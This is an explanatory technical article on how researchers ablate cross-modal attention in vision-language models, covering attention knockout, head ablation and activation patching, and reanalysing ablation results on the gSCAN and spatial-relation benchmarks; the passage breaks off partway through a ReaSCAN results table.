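# Ablating attention in vision-language models: what removing cross-modal attention shows about what a network relies on

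## How networks combine image and text, and what it means to remove a part

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces an answer, usually in text. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, write captions and follow instructions that refer to a scene. To answer "Is the dog to the left of the cat?" without guessing, a model has to combine information from the image with the question. Transformer models do this with attention, a mechanism by which one position in the input reads from others. In cross-modal attention, positions in one modality (image or text) read from positions in the other.

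Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a network or its input and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Researchers often ablate cross-modal attention to find out how much a model depends on it. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021) describes ablation as a test that a hypothesis can fail. If a model relies on some input, removing that input should change its performance, so a lack of change counts against the hypothesis. How far this reasoning holds depends on exactly what the researcher removed, and understanding that takes some knowledge of how these networks work.

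### Tokens, attention and layers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, a network architecture that works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of one. In an image, it is usually a small square patch or a region around an object that a separate detector has found. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer.

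In an attention step the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query of the reading token meets the key of every token it may read from, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it takes in. With the mask written out, the formula for all tokens at once is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

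Here the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $QK^{\top}$ contains the match between every query and every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, stops these scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The mask $M$ is zero where reading is allowed and minus infinity where it is not. The softmax then turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of one reading token into weights:

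$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The attention weights are never negative and always add up to one. A score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero. Language models use this to stop a token from attending to later tokens, since otherwise the model could copy the next word instead of predicting it.

Each layer runs several such attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight per layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the usual way of combining heads is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and adding the results. A researcher can therefore delete one head without changing what the other heads in that layer compute.

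After attention, a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Neither step overwrites the token's vector. Each adds to it:

$$h_i^{\ell}=h_i^{\ell-1}+a_i^{\ell}+f_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output and $f_i^{\ell}$ the feed-forward output. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Information that a layer has written into it stays there unless a later layer removes it. So if the token for "dog" takes in something about the picture at layer 5, it normally still carries it at layer 20, and blocking its view of the image at layer 20 comes too late to undo that. After the last layer, a language model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

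Attention is the only one of these operations that moves information between positions, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Any information about the image in a word's token must therefore have arrived through attention.

### Two streams or one sequence

The older of the two main designs processes image and text in separate streams of layers. *ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) has one stream for text and another for image regions, with an object detector supplying 10 to 36 regions per image. The streams exchange information at certain depths through co-attentional layers, where the keys and values of each modality go to the attention block of the other. This lets words attend to image regions and image regions attend to words. Lu and colleagues chose this design partly because the modalities may need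 different amounts of processing, since the region features already come out of a deep network and the words do not. Cross-modal attention is a separate part of a model of this type, so an engineer can build the same network without it.

The newer design puts image and text into one sequence. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), an image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features. A trained matrix converts each feature into a vector of the same length as a word embedding, and a language model processes these visual tokens along with the words of the question. LLaVA 1.5 uses 576 visual tokens per image, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Later versions replace the single matrix with a small network, but the connection remains simple, and *From Pixels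 to Prompts* (2026) attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to its training on instructions rather than its architecture.

In a LLaVA-type model, cross-modal attention is the block of entries in each layer's attention matrix where text tokens attend to image tokens. The model has no separate cross-modal module to remove, because the same heads, with the same learned matrices, also handle attention among text tokens. When the image comes first in the sequence, as it usually does, the causal mask lets text tokens attend to image tokens but not the reverse.

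The model produces its answer at the final token, and visual information can reach that token in two ways. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct pathway, in which the final token attends to the image tokens, from a text-mediated pathway, in which the question tokens first attend to the image tokens and the final token then attends to the question tokens. Both pathways consist of attention links, so a researcher can block either one.

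Some models fall between the two designs. VisualBERT and UNITER process image and text in a single stream but without the one-way mask, so image and text tokens can attend to each other. Flamingo connects its image features to a language model through gated cross-attention, which Liu and colleagues mention as a more sophisticated alternative to their own method.

### Why researchers intervene instead of reading the weights

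Attention weights record how much weight a model gives each image patch when it processes a word, but they may not show what the model relied on. Early work on text models often assumed that they did, and Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how researchers came to challenge that reading. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found heads that seemed to do recognisable grammatical work, such as linking a verb to its object. The same year, Jain and Wallace showed that attention patterns very different from the learned ones could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found only a weak correlation between attention weights and gradient-based measures of importance. Removing a token with a high weight often changed little, while removing one with a low weight was sometimes catastrophic.

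Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the two camps were asking for different things. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person and faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. Attention maps can easily be plausible without being faithful. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention weights are good for generating hypotheses, but that testing them requires an intervention.

The way attention is computed suggests why attention weights are a poor guide to what a network relies on. A token receives each value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so a large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. The token labels on an attention map also become less reliable with depth. By the middle of the network, the token for "dog" may carry a good deal of visual information, so a final token that gives all its weight to "dog" and none to the image may still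 receive information about the image.

### Four operations called ablation

Whatever a researcher removes, the measured effect is a subtraction:

$$\text{effect}=\text{score of the full model}-\text{score of the ablated model}$$

The effect is positive if the model did worse without the part and negative if it did better. The signs swap when the measure is a loss, because a lower loss is better. The literature uses "ablation" for at least four different operations, and the same number means something different for each.

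In a retrained ablation, researchers train a new model without the component and compare it with the full one. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* with a ViLBERT-like network. gSCAN is a benchmark in which an agent on a grid carries out written commands, and one of their variants has no cross-modal attention in its encoder. Because the new model can learn another way of doing the task during training, the comparison shows what having the component contributes over the course of learning. It does not show what the component does inside the full model, which is left unchanged.

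Input ablation replaces the image or the text with uninformative content and leaves the network itself unchanged. Frank and colleagues asked models to fill in masked words after swapping image regions for the average feature vector of their evaluation data. For the reverse test, they replaced words with mask tokens. Neo and colleagues replaced selected visual tokens in LLaVA with an average computed from 50,000 images. Input ablation removes the information at its source, which blocks every route to the answer at once, so it cannot show which route the information would have taken.

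Attention knockout blocks chosen links in a trained model by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, the same method used to mask future words. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed it for text-only models in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, inspired by how biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Doing this in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to links between image and question. Of the four operations, this one comes closest to removing only cross-modal attention from a LLaVA-type model, since it can stop text tokens from attending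 to image tokens while leaving all other links in place.

Head ablation replaces the output of one attention head with zeros, an average or the head's output on another example, and the choice of replacement can affect the result. Testing each head once in a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads takes $L \times H$ evaluations. Kadem and Zheng describe how Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT this way. In a LLaVA-type model, a single head may carry information both from image to text and from word to word, so ablating it removes both.

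### A knockout worked through

Suppose the final token reads from two image tokens and two text tokens, and that one head gives them these weights:

| Token | Weight before | Weight with the image blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Image token 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Image token 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Text token 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Text token 2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The knockout sets the two image scores to minus infinity, so their terms in the softmax become zero. The text tokens' scores stay the same, but the denominator shrinks to 0.6 of its previous value, so their weights rise from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 and 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33. The final token no longer attends to the image, and it also weights the text two thirds more heavily than before.

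In general, if the blocked tokens held a share $m$ of the weight, knockout multiplies every remaining weight by $1/(1-m)$. This hardly matters for a head with 5% of its attention on the image. For a head with 90% on the image, the text weights become ten times as large, which may never have happened in training. Salazar and colleagues mention this renormalisation in passing. Because of it, a drop in score after a knockout can come from the missing image, the amplified text or both, and the score alone doesn't show which. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax also has a side effect. It would leave the text at 0.4 and 0.2, but the weights would then add up to only 0.6, and the head's output would usually be weaker than normal.

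### Necessary, sufficient, or used

Researchers may run an ablation study to support any of three claims about a component. The component is necessary if the model cannot do the task without it. It is sufficient if the model can do the task with the information from that component alone. It is used if the model's answer depends on the information it carries in an ordinary run, with nothing blocked.

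Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two toy circuits to show the difference between necessary and sufficient components. In both circuits, components A and B feed into C. If C needs both inputs, removing either one breaks the output, so each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If C needs only one input, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. Someone who removed A and B one at a time from this second circuit would see no effect and might conclude that neither matters, although removing both would break the output. Real networks contain arrangements of the second kind, and some show self-repair, where later parts compensate for an ablated earlier part.

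Ablating part of a trained model most directly tests whether the model needs that part. The standard test of whether the model uses it is activation patching, which copies internal states from a run on one input into a run on another to see whether the answer follows them. For example, a model might be asked the same question about two pictures, one with a red square on the left and one with it on the right. Researchers run the model on the second picture and save its internal states. They then run it on the first picture, but at one layer they replace the states of the question's tokens with the saved ones and let the computation continue. If the answer changes from "left" to "right", the model was getting the position from the question's tokens at that layer, and if the answer stays "left", it was getting the position from somewhere else.

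Salazar and colleagues turn the outcome into a restoration score:

$$\text{restoration}=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde y)-P_{\text{original}}(\tilde y)}{P_{\text{other}}(\tilde y)-P_{\text{original}}(\tilde y)}$$

where $\tilde y$ is the correct answer for the other picture and $P_{\text{other}}$ its probability in the run on that picture. Say "right" has a probability of 0.02 in the original run, 0.92 in the other run and 0.47 after patching. The score is then 0.45 / 0.90, or one half. Zero means that the patch did not move the answer towards "right" at all, and one that it moved it the whole way.

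Heimersheim and Nanda classify this kind of overwriting as a test of necessity, because it checks whether the original behaviour breaks. The argument for also reading it as a test of use is that the answer changes in a specific direction. Almost any damage can make a model stop answering "left", but it is much harder to see how damage alone would make it consistently answer "right" when patched, across many pairs. The patched states also come from a run on a real picture, so they tend to be closer than zeros to what the network normally handles.

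To test sufficiency, Salazar and colleagues give the model an image of pure noise and copy in the text-token states from a run on the real picture. If the model then answers correctly, those states contained enough information to produce the answer. All these tests measure only the effect of the difference between the inputs the researcher chose, so a result for left versus right does not carry over to colour.

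### Test sets, floors and ceilings

The effect of ablating a component depends on the test set. This matters most with generalisation splits, which are test sets built to differ from the training data in one controlled way. In one gSCAN split, for instance, the agent must go to red squares, which were never the target during training. A model can do well on ordinary test examples and fail on such a split, and a component that helps on the ordinary examples may be useless or harmful on the split.

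Accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect when the full model scores very low or very high. A floor effect occurs when the full model already scores so low that an ablation cannot show its harm. On two of the eight original gSCAN test sets, the full model of Qiu and colleagues gets 0% of the action sequences right, so no removal could lower its score. A ceiling effect occurs when the full model scores so high that an ablation can weaken it without changing its score. Salazar and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, answers 100% of the questions about their synthetic images correctly. An ablation could make the model much less sure of every answer, but the measured effect would be zero as long as the model still ranked the right answer first. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a continuous measure in exploratory work, above all the difference between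 the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong answer.

Accuracy without any image is also often above zero. The same Qwen model gets 24% and 25% without an image on the two synthetic tasks about position, about what guessing among four positions would give. The usable scale on those tasks therefore runs from 25% to 100%, so an ablation that lowers accuracy by 37 points has removed about half of what the image contributed.

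## Training without cross-modal attention: results across the gSCAN test splits

In November 2021, Qiu and colleagues published an ablation in which they retrained a network without cross-modal attention. The network had only about 3 million parameters, far fewer than current vision-language models have, but the result is still useful because they measured the effect on eleven test sets, most of which differ from the training data in one known way. Without cross-modal attention, scores fell sharply on some sets, barely changed on others and rose by more than 25 points on two.

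### The grid world and its commands

Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) introduced gSCAN, short for grounded SCAN, in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. gSCAN builds on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model turns commands such as "walk left" into a sequence of actions. Each SCAN command always has the same answer because the task has no surroundings. gSCAN adds a grid of objects on which the answer depends, so "the small circle" may refer to a different object in each grid.

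In the splits discussed here, each scene is a six-by-six grid containing an agent and several objects, each with one of four colours, three shapes and four sizes. The network receives 16 numbers for each cell, which encode the colour, shape and size of any object there, whether the agent is in the cell and which way it faces. The benchmark therefore tests how a network combines a scene with a sentence, without also requiring it to recognise objects in pixels.

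A small grammar generates the commands, each with a verb (walk to, push or pull), a description of the target and sometimes an adverb. "Hesitantly" means pausing after every step, "while spinning" means turning in a full circle before every step, and "cautiously" means looking both ways before crossing into the next cell. "While zigzagging" means alternating between horizontal and vertical steps. Objects of size 1 and 2 are light and move one cell per push, while objects of size 3 and 4 are heavy and need two pushes per cell. If a command contains "small" or "big", the grid always includes a similar object of another size, so the network needs the word to identify the target.

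Each action in the output sequence is one of six: walk, push, pull, stay, turn left or turn right. Suppose the command is "walk to the red circle hesitantly", the agent faces east, and the circle is two cells east and one south. The correct sequence is walk, stay, walk, stay, turn right, walk, stay. Qiu and colleagues score by exact match, so an answer missing one "stay" counts as wrong even though the agent reaches the circle.

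### The eight original test splits

One training set of 367,933 examples serves all eight splits. Ruis and colleagues kept certain combinations out of it and used them for testing.

| Split | Missing from training | Example of a test case |
|---|---|---|
| A: random | Nothing systematic | A familiar command with the objects in new places |
| B: yellow squares | Yellow squares described by colour and shape | "Walk to the yellow square" |
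| C: red squares | Red squares as targets | "Walk to the red square" |
| D: novel direction | Targets south-west of the agent | A circle two cells west and one cell south |
| E: relativity | Circles of size 2 described as "small" | "Walk to the small circle", where the other circle has size 3 |
| F: class inference | Pushing squares of size 3 | "Push the square", which takes two pushes per cell |
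| G: adverb | "Cautiously", apart from one example | "Walk to the circle cautiously" |
| H: adverb to verb | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | "Pull the square while spinning" |

The training data contains the parts of each missing combination. Yellow squares are the target 16,725 times, but the commands call them "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". Red squares appear often, but only as background objects. For split F, the training set has 7,656 examples of pulling a square of size 3, which also takes two actions per cell. For split H, it has 66,229 examples with "while spinning" and 68,700 with "pull", but none with both.

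*Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) divides these splits into two groups. In B, C, E and F, the network has to understand a new combination of inputs, but the required actions follow familiar patterns. In D, G and H, the action sequence has a new pattern. For instance, an agent that faces east and has to go west and then south needs three left turns spread over its route, and no training example has the same arrangement.

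Ruis and colleagues tested a recurrent network, an older type that processes a command word by word. It scored 97.69% on the random split and 92.52% on split F, but only 54.96% on B, 35.02% on E, 23.51% on C, 22.70% on H, and 0% on D and G.

### What each removal leaves in place

Qiu and colleagues' 2021 transformer has six encoder blocks and six decoder blocks, each with eight attention heads. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) note in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* that its encoder uses cross-modal attention in every layer, with words attending to grid cells and grid cells to words. The encoder has no attention within each stream, which Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal added in their own later model, so the word "small" cannot attend to the word "circle". The two words can affect each other only through grid cells that exchange information with both.

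The decoder produces the actions one at a time. Each of its blocks attends to the actions so far and then to the encoder's output, which is a single sequence containing both the words and the grid cells.

Qiu and colleagues trained three reduced versions of this network:

- **-X** has no cross-modal attention in the encoder. The decoder still attends to both words and cells, so it can combine them while it generates the actions. One decoder block could collect "red" and "square" from the words, for example, and a later block could use them to find the matching cell.
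- **-V** has no visual attention in the decoder, which attends only to the words. The encoder is complete. Information about the grid can reach the decoder only if the words have already taken it in, much as in the text-mediated pathway of later models.
- **-T** has no textual attention in the decoder, which attends only to the grid cells. The command, including an adverb that corresponds to nothing on the grid, has to reach the decoder through the cells.

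Even -X combines image and text in the decoder, so it tests whether the two need to be combined earlier.

Qiu and colleagues do not say what, if anything, took the place of the removed attention. This matters a good deal for -X. If they simply deleted it, the encoder has no attention left and processes each word in isolation. If they replaced it with attention within each stream, -X lost one ability and gained another, since its words can now attend to each other. They do give a size of around 3 million parameters for all variants. By a rough count, with the usual four 128-by-128 matrices per attention block, the encoder's cross-modal attention accounts for

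$$6 \times 2 \times 4 \times 128^2 \approx 0.79 \text{ million}$$

parameters, where 6 is the number of blocks and 2 the number of streams. Deleting them would leave a network closer to 2 million, so replacement seems more likely, but "around 3 million" is too loose to settle it.

The initial learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, also differed. It was 0.0016 with cross-modal attention and 0.0008 without it. Choosing a suitable rate for each network can be fairer than using one rate for both, but the comparison is then between two training setups as well as two architectures, and Qiu and colleagues report no run that separates their effects.

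### Results on the original splits

Qiu and colleagues trained each network five times. The table gives the mean percentage of exact matches and the standard deviation across runs.

| Split | Full network | -V | -T | -X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.95 ± 0.02 | 99.73 ± 0.27 | 99.96 ± 0.01 | 96.69 ± 4.32 |
| B | 99.90 ± 0.06 | 97.55 ± 2.57 | 95.65 ± 5.48 | 31.42 ± 11.39 |
| C | 99.25 ± 0.91 | 97.71 ± 1.69 | 96.07 ± 4.61 | 32.39 ± 6.95 |
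| E | 99.02 ± 1.16 | 87.67 ± 10.69 | 96.04 ± 5.15 | 43.19 ± 22.82 |
| F | 99.98 ± 0.01 | 99.85 ± 0.24 | 99.98 ± 0.01 | 96.50 ± 4.72 |

Removing cross-modal attention lowers scores by 68 points on split B, 67 on C and 56 on E, but by only about 3 on A and F. Without it, the network still follows nearly all ordinary commands, so combining words and cells in the decoder is enough for those. It fails on B, C and E, where it has to identify the target from a description it did not have to resolve in training. On F, the target is easy to identify, and the new part is how hard to push it.

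Scores of 31% to 43% may also overstate what -X can do on those splits, because guesses are sometimes correct. Ruis and colleagues calculate that on split C, an agent that picks an object at random and walks to it correctly would succeed on 50% of commands that say only "the square", 17% of those that say "the red square" and 8% of those that also give a size. On split E, their recurrent network got 53% of the commands that mentioned a colour right, about what it would get by choosing at random between two circles of that colour. Qiu and colleagues do not break down the -X scores by the wording of the command, but the model's overall scores on C and E are not far above those of the recurrent network.

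The full network beat all seven methods that Qiu and colleagues compared it with on five of the eight splits. They suggest it did so because attention runs in both directions, whereas in most earlier systems only the text attended to the scene. The ablation does not test this, because -X removes both directions. The right comparison would have been a network in which the words attend to the cells but not the reverse.

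The ablations did not cover splits D, G and H, where the full network scored 0%, 0% and 22.16%. Comparing the agent's final position with the target's showed that it ended up in the right cell in 97.91% of cases on G and 88.16% on H, so it usually found the object but got the manner wrong. On D it reached the correct row in 45% of cases and the correct column in 33%, but never both. The decoder's attention still often fell on the right cell, which suggests that the difficulty lay in producing the unfamiliar route.

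Later models still score near zero on D and G. *Syntax-Guided Transformers* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2023), which restricts attention between words according to the grammar of the command, reports 0% on both splits and about 24% on H. Spilsbury and colleagues reached 80% on H by having one model generate worked examples for another, but only 3% on D and 0% on G. The available ablation results therefore cover the splits that test understanding of the command, and do not show whether cross-modal attention helps to produce new sequences of actions.

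### How much of the difference is noise

Qiu and colleagues write that removing the decoder's visual attention "significantly" worsens E, that removing its textual attention changes almost nothing, and that removing cross-modal attention "significantly degrades all splits". They report no significance tests, but the standard deviations allow a rough one. With five runs per network, it divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

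$$t=\frac{m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{ablated}}}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{full}}^2+s_{\text{ablated}}^2)/5}}$$

where $m$ is a mean and $s$ a standard deviation. When nearly all the spread comes from one of the two networks, as it does here, $t$ has to exceed about 2.8 to reach the usual 5% level.

For E under -V, the difference is 11.35 points with a standard error of 4.81, so $t$ is 2.4, which is suggestive but not conclusive. For B under -T, the difference is 4.25 points and $t$ is 1.7. The visual removal hurt E more on average than the textual removal hurt B, but five runs are too few to firmly establish either effect. They are also too few to rule out harm from -T, since its mean on B, C and E is 3 to 4 points below that of the full network.

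The broad claim about -X holds for splits B, C and E, where $t$ is 13, 21 and 5.5, but $t$ is only about 1.7 on A and F. The runs on A cannot be spread evenly around their mean of 96.69%, since no run can score above 100%. Four runs at 98.6% and one at 89% would produce almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. In that case, removing cross-modal attention would typically lower the score on ordinary commands by little more than one point, with an occasional bad run. With scores this close to the ceiling, the test is only a guide, and the individual runs would be more informative than the mean.

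### Commands about spatial relations

The failures on splits D, G and H had little to do with linking words to objects, and the full network had nearly solved the other five splits. Qiu and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, called GSRR in later papers, where the target is harder to find. Its commands contain no adverbs and identify the target by its relation to another object, as in "walk to a blue square north of a red circle". The relations are "next to" and the eight compass directions.

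The grid also contains distractors with the same colour, shape and size as the target. In the example, a second blue square might be south of the red circle, or north of some other object. A network that looks only for a blue square has to guess between them. To identify the target reliably, it also needs to use the reference object and the target's relation to it.

There are about 32,000 different commands and 259,088 training examples. The splits are:

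| Split | Missing from training | Example of a test case |
|---|---|---|
| I: random | Nothing systematic | Familiar kinds of command on new grids |
| II: visual | Red squares as target or reference | "A red square next to a blue circle" |
| III: relation | Green squares combined with blue circles | "A green square east of a blue circle" |
| IV: referent | Yellow squares as the target | "A yellow square west of a red circle" |
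| V: relative position 1 | Targets north of their reference | "A blue square north of a red circle" |
| VI: relative position 2 | Targets south-west of their reference | "A blue square south west of a red circle" |

Splits D and VI have similar names but test different things. In D, the target is south-west of the agent, so reaching it requires a new sequence of moves. In VI, the target is south-west of another object, and the agent may reach it by an entirely familiar route.

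### Results on the spatial-relation splits

The same removals give a very different picture here:

| Split | Full network | -V | -T | -X | Change under -X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 94.66 ± 0.24 | 94.70 ± 0.23 | 94.58 ± 0.26 | 92.71 ± 0.90 | −1.95 |
| II | 64.41 ± 4.52 | 62.42 ± 7.12 | 59.75 ± 4.18 | 46.65 ± 2.20 | −17.76 |
| III | 94.89 ± 0.20 | 94.90 ± 0.25 | 94.91 ± 0.30 | 92.88 ± 0.79 | −2.01 |
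| IV | 49.58 ± 3.47 | 36.15 ± 16.42 | 35.07 ± 13.73 | 10.76 ± 1.76 | −38.82 |
| V | 59.29 ± 5.63 | 58.95 ± 6.48 | 59.21 ± 6.39 | 86.34 ± 1.50 | +27.05 |
| VI | 49.50 ± 6.49 | 49.40 ± 5.66 | 47.91 ± 8.28 | 87.10 ± 2.15 | +37.60 |

Cross-modal attention also helps on II and IV, which involve new combinations of colour and shape, as it did on B and C. Removing it lowers the score by 39 points on IV, compared with 68 on B. But the full network scored only 50 on IV, so the relative drop is larger there, at 78% compared with 69% on B.

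The network without cross-modal attention does far better on splits V and VI, and its results also vary less from run to run. Noise is not a plausible explanation for the gains, since $t$ is about 10 for V and 12 for VI by the same rough test. The 2-point drops on I and III are small but probably real, because results on those splits barely vary between runs. The evidence for them is stronger than for the 3-point drops on A and F.

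Removing the decoder's visual or textual attention barely changes the results on splits V and VI. The full network's weakness on these splits remains when the decoder attends to only one of the two streams, provided that the encoder still mixes them. On split IV, either removal lowers the mean by 13 to 15 points, but the standard deviations are 14 and 16 points, so these effects are uncertain.

The three older types of network that Qiu and colleagues tested show a similar pattern of scores to -X. They score 75% to 82% on V and VI, well above the full transformer, but only 5% to 11% on IV. One is the recurrent network from the original benchmark, and the other two add modules for fusing text and image or for comparing objects. None has the transformer's two-way exchange between words and cells in the encoder. The high scores of -X on V and VI therefore seem unlikely to come only from its lower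 learning rate or an accident of its training.

### An average that hides the effect

Papers on this dataset often summarise a network by its mean score on splits II to VI. For the full network that is

$$\frac{64.41+94.89+49.58+59.29+49.50}{5}=63.5$$

which is also the figure that Sikarwar and colleagues and Kamali and Kordjamshidi list for it. For the network without cross-modal attention it is

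$$\frac{46.65+92.88+10.76+86.34+87.10}{5}=64.7$$

Removing cross-modal attention changed scores on individual splits by between −39 and +38 points. These changes happen to cancel out, so someone who saw only the two overall scores would conclude that cross-modal attention makes almost no difference or does slight harm.

The near-tie in mean scores depends on which splits the designers included. Without split VI, the full network would average 67.0 and -X 59.2, clearly favoring cross-modal attention. Without split IV, -X would clearly lead, with 78.2 to the full network's 67.0. On the five original splits in the ablation, the full network averages 99.6 and -X averages 60.0.

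Weighting by the number of examples does not solve the problem, because the sizes of the splits reflect how the designers generated the data, not how often anyone would need each kind of generalisation. According to the TensorFlow dataset catalogue, split II has 62,250 examples, III has 6,285, IV has 30,492, and V and VI have about 41,500 each. Weighting by these counts widens the gap slightly, giving means of 58.4 with cross-modal attention and 60.5 without it.

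### Less training data

Both networks learn from scratch, so the measured effect of removing cross-modal attention also depends on the amount of training data. Qiu and colleagues retrained both networks on progressively smaller portions of the data. With cross-modal attention, scores on most splits began to drop sharply when the network had less than about 40% of the data (about 144,000 examples in the original dataset). Without it, scores on the original splits began to drop sharply below about 70% (252,000 examples), and any reduction in data lowered scores on the spatial-relation splits.

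Cross-modal attention raised the network's final score on many splits and also let it learn from fewer examples. The effect of removing it therefore depends on the amount of training data. With half the original data, the full network would still score close to its best, but -X would already have declined, so removing cross-modal attention would look more damaging.

Qiu and colleagues then simplified the language. They removed cylinders from both datasets, along with blue and "while zigzagging" from the original one and "next to" from the new one. This left around 110,000 and 74,000 training examples. The full network now needed a larger share of the examples, more than 80%. They suggest that it encountered fewer combinations overall and so needed a larger share of them to learn how words relate to objects. Part of the rise comes from the smaller total, since 80% of 110,000 is 88,000, fewer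 than the 144,000 examples the network needed before.

### Familiar and unfamiliar directions

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the results on V and VI could be explained by the full network handling compass directions badly in general. They used examples from the random split whose directions were close to the missing ones but had occurred in training. These were north-west and north-east for V, and south and west for VI.

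| Relations | Full network | -X |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, close to V (north-west, north-east) | 95.52 | 93.14 |
| New, split V (north) | 59.29 | 86.34 |
| Familiar, close to VI (south, west) | 95.43 | 93.90 |
| New, split VI (south-west) | 49.50 | 87.10 |

The full network beats -X, the version trained without cross-modal attention, by 2.4 and 1.5 points on familiar directions. It falls behind only on new directions, where it loses 36 points on split V and 46 on split VI, while -X loses about 7 on each.

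Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that the full network overfits, meaning that it learns regularities which hold in the training data but not beyond it. The results fit this hypothesis, since a network that overfits does slightly better on familiar material and much worse on new material. But they do not identify the regularity, and the full network generalises better than -X on B, C, E, II and IV, so any overfitting must affect only certain kinds of new material. They mention regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage overfitting, as a possible remedy and leave it to future research. A later model by Sikarwar and colleagues keeps cross-modal attention and scores 99.5% on V and 96.5% on VI, so cross-modal attention need not cause the failure.

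## Why removing cross-modal attention helped on two splits

Cross-modal attention does not by itself make a network worse at handling the new directions in splits V and VI. GroCoT, the later network by Sikarwar and colleagues, uses cross-modal attention and scores 99.5% on split V and 96.5% on split VI.

Removing cross-modal attention added 27 points on split V and 38 on split VI in the network of Qiu and colleagues, but could add at most 0.5 and 3.5 points in GroCoT. The harm from cross-modal attention therefore depended on something else in Qiu and colleagues' network or its training.

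### What GroCoT does differently

Qiu and colleagues first pass the grid through a convolutional network, which combines each cell with the cells around it. Sikarwar and colleagues argue that this works poorly for objects far apart, unless the filters cover a large area. GroCoT instead treats each cell as a separate token and adds its row and column as two numbers. Between its cross-modal layers, it also has self-attention layers, in which words attend to words and cells to cells.

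The row and column numbers may make new directions easier for the network. An object south-west of another is in a lower row and a column further left, and both differences appeared in training, in commands with "south" and "west". But the convolutional network cannot be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues mention no change to it in -X, their version without cross-modal attention, which scored 86% and 87%.

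-X may also have improved on splits V and VI because it gained attention within each stream, which the original network lacks. Qiu and colleagues don't make clear whether they added this attention when they removed cross-modal attention. Adding it to the original network and changing nothing else would test this explanation. Sikarwar and colleagues did that on another benchmark, but report no such run for V and VI.

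GroCoT also trained for 100 epochs instead of 40, with an initial learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.0016. Sikarwar and colleagues chose the final version of each network by its score on a validation set that included a few examples from every held-out split. The network never trained on these examples, but this choice favours versions that happen to generalise well.

Later runs make a lucky result unlikely. Kamali and Kordjamshidi, who built on GroCoT and selected networks in the same way, got 99.0% on V and 97.4% on VI, with standard deviations below one point over three runs. Spilsbury and colleagues report selecting networks only on ordinary examples. Their plain Transformer scored 82% on V and 81% on VI, but at least 99% on the other four splits. When they gave a Transformer similar training examples along with each command, it reached 97% and 90%. Networks can therefore score high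 without being selected on the held-out splits, but that selection may explain part of GroCoT's lead over the plain Transformer.

### ReaSCAN

The ablation by Sikarwar and colleagues shows how much the effect of one component can depend on the others. They tested GroCoT's changes one by one on ReaSCAN, so the ablation doesn't show which of the changes solved splits V and VI.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) criticised gSCAN in *ReaSCAN* because a network can often succeed without combining the words of a command. For example, word order never matters, and on the yellow-square split the network needs both colour and shape in only 62.7% of cases. In another 25.2%, "yellow" alone identifies the target.

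ReaSCAN adds clauses such as "that is in the same row as a red box". Other relations include being in the same column, having the same colour, shape or size, and being inside a box. Wu and colleagues also chose the distractors so that particular mistakes lead to the wrong object. Some distractors fit the command if a network swaps the descriptions of two objects, and others fit if it ignores a clause.

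| Split | New in the test set | Original network | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | "Yellow square" in the command | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| A2 | Red squares as targets | 58.9 | 93.1 |
| A3 | "Small cylinder" in the command | 93.3 | 98.9 |
| B1 | A small red circle together with a big blue square | 79.8 | 93.9 |
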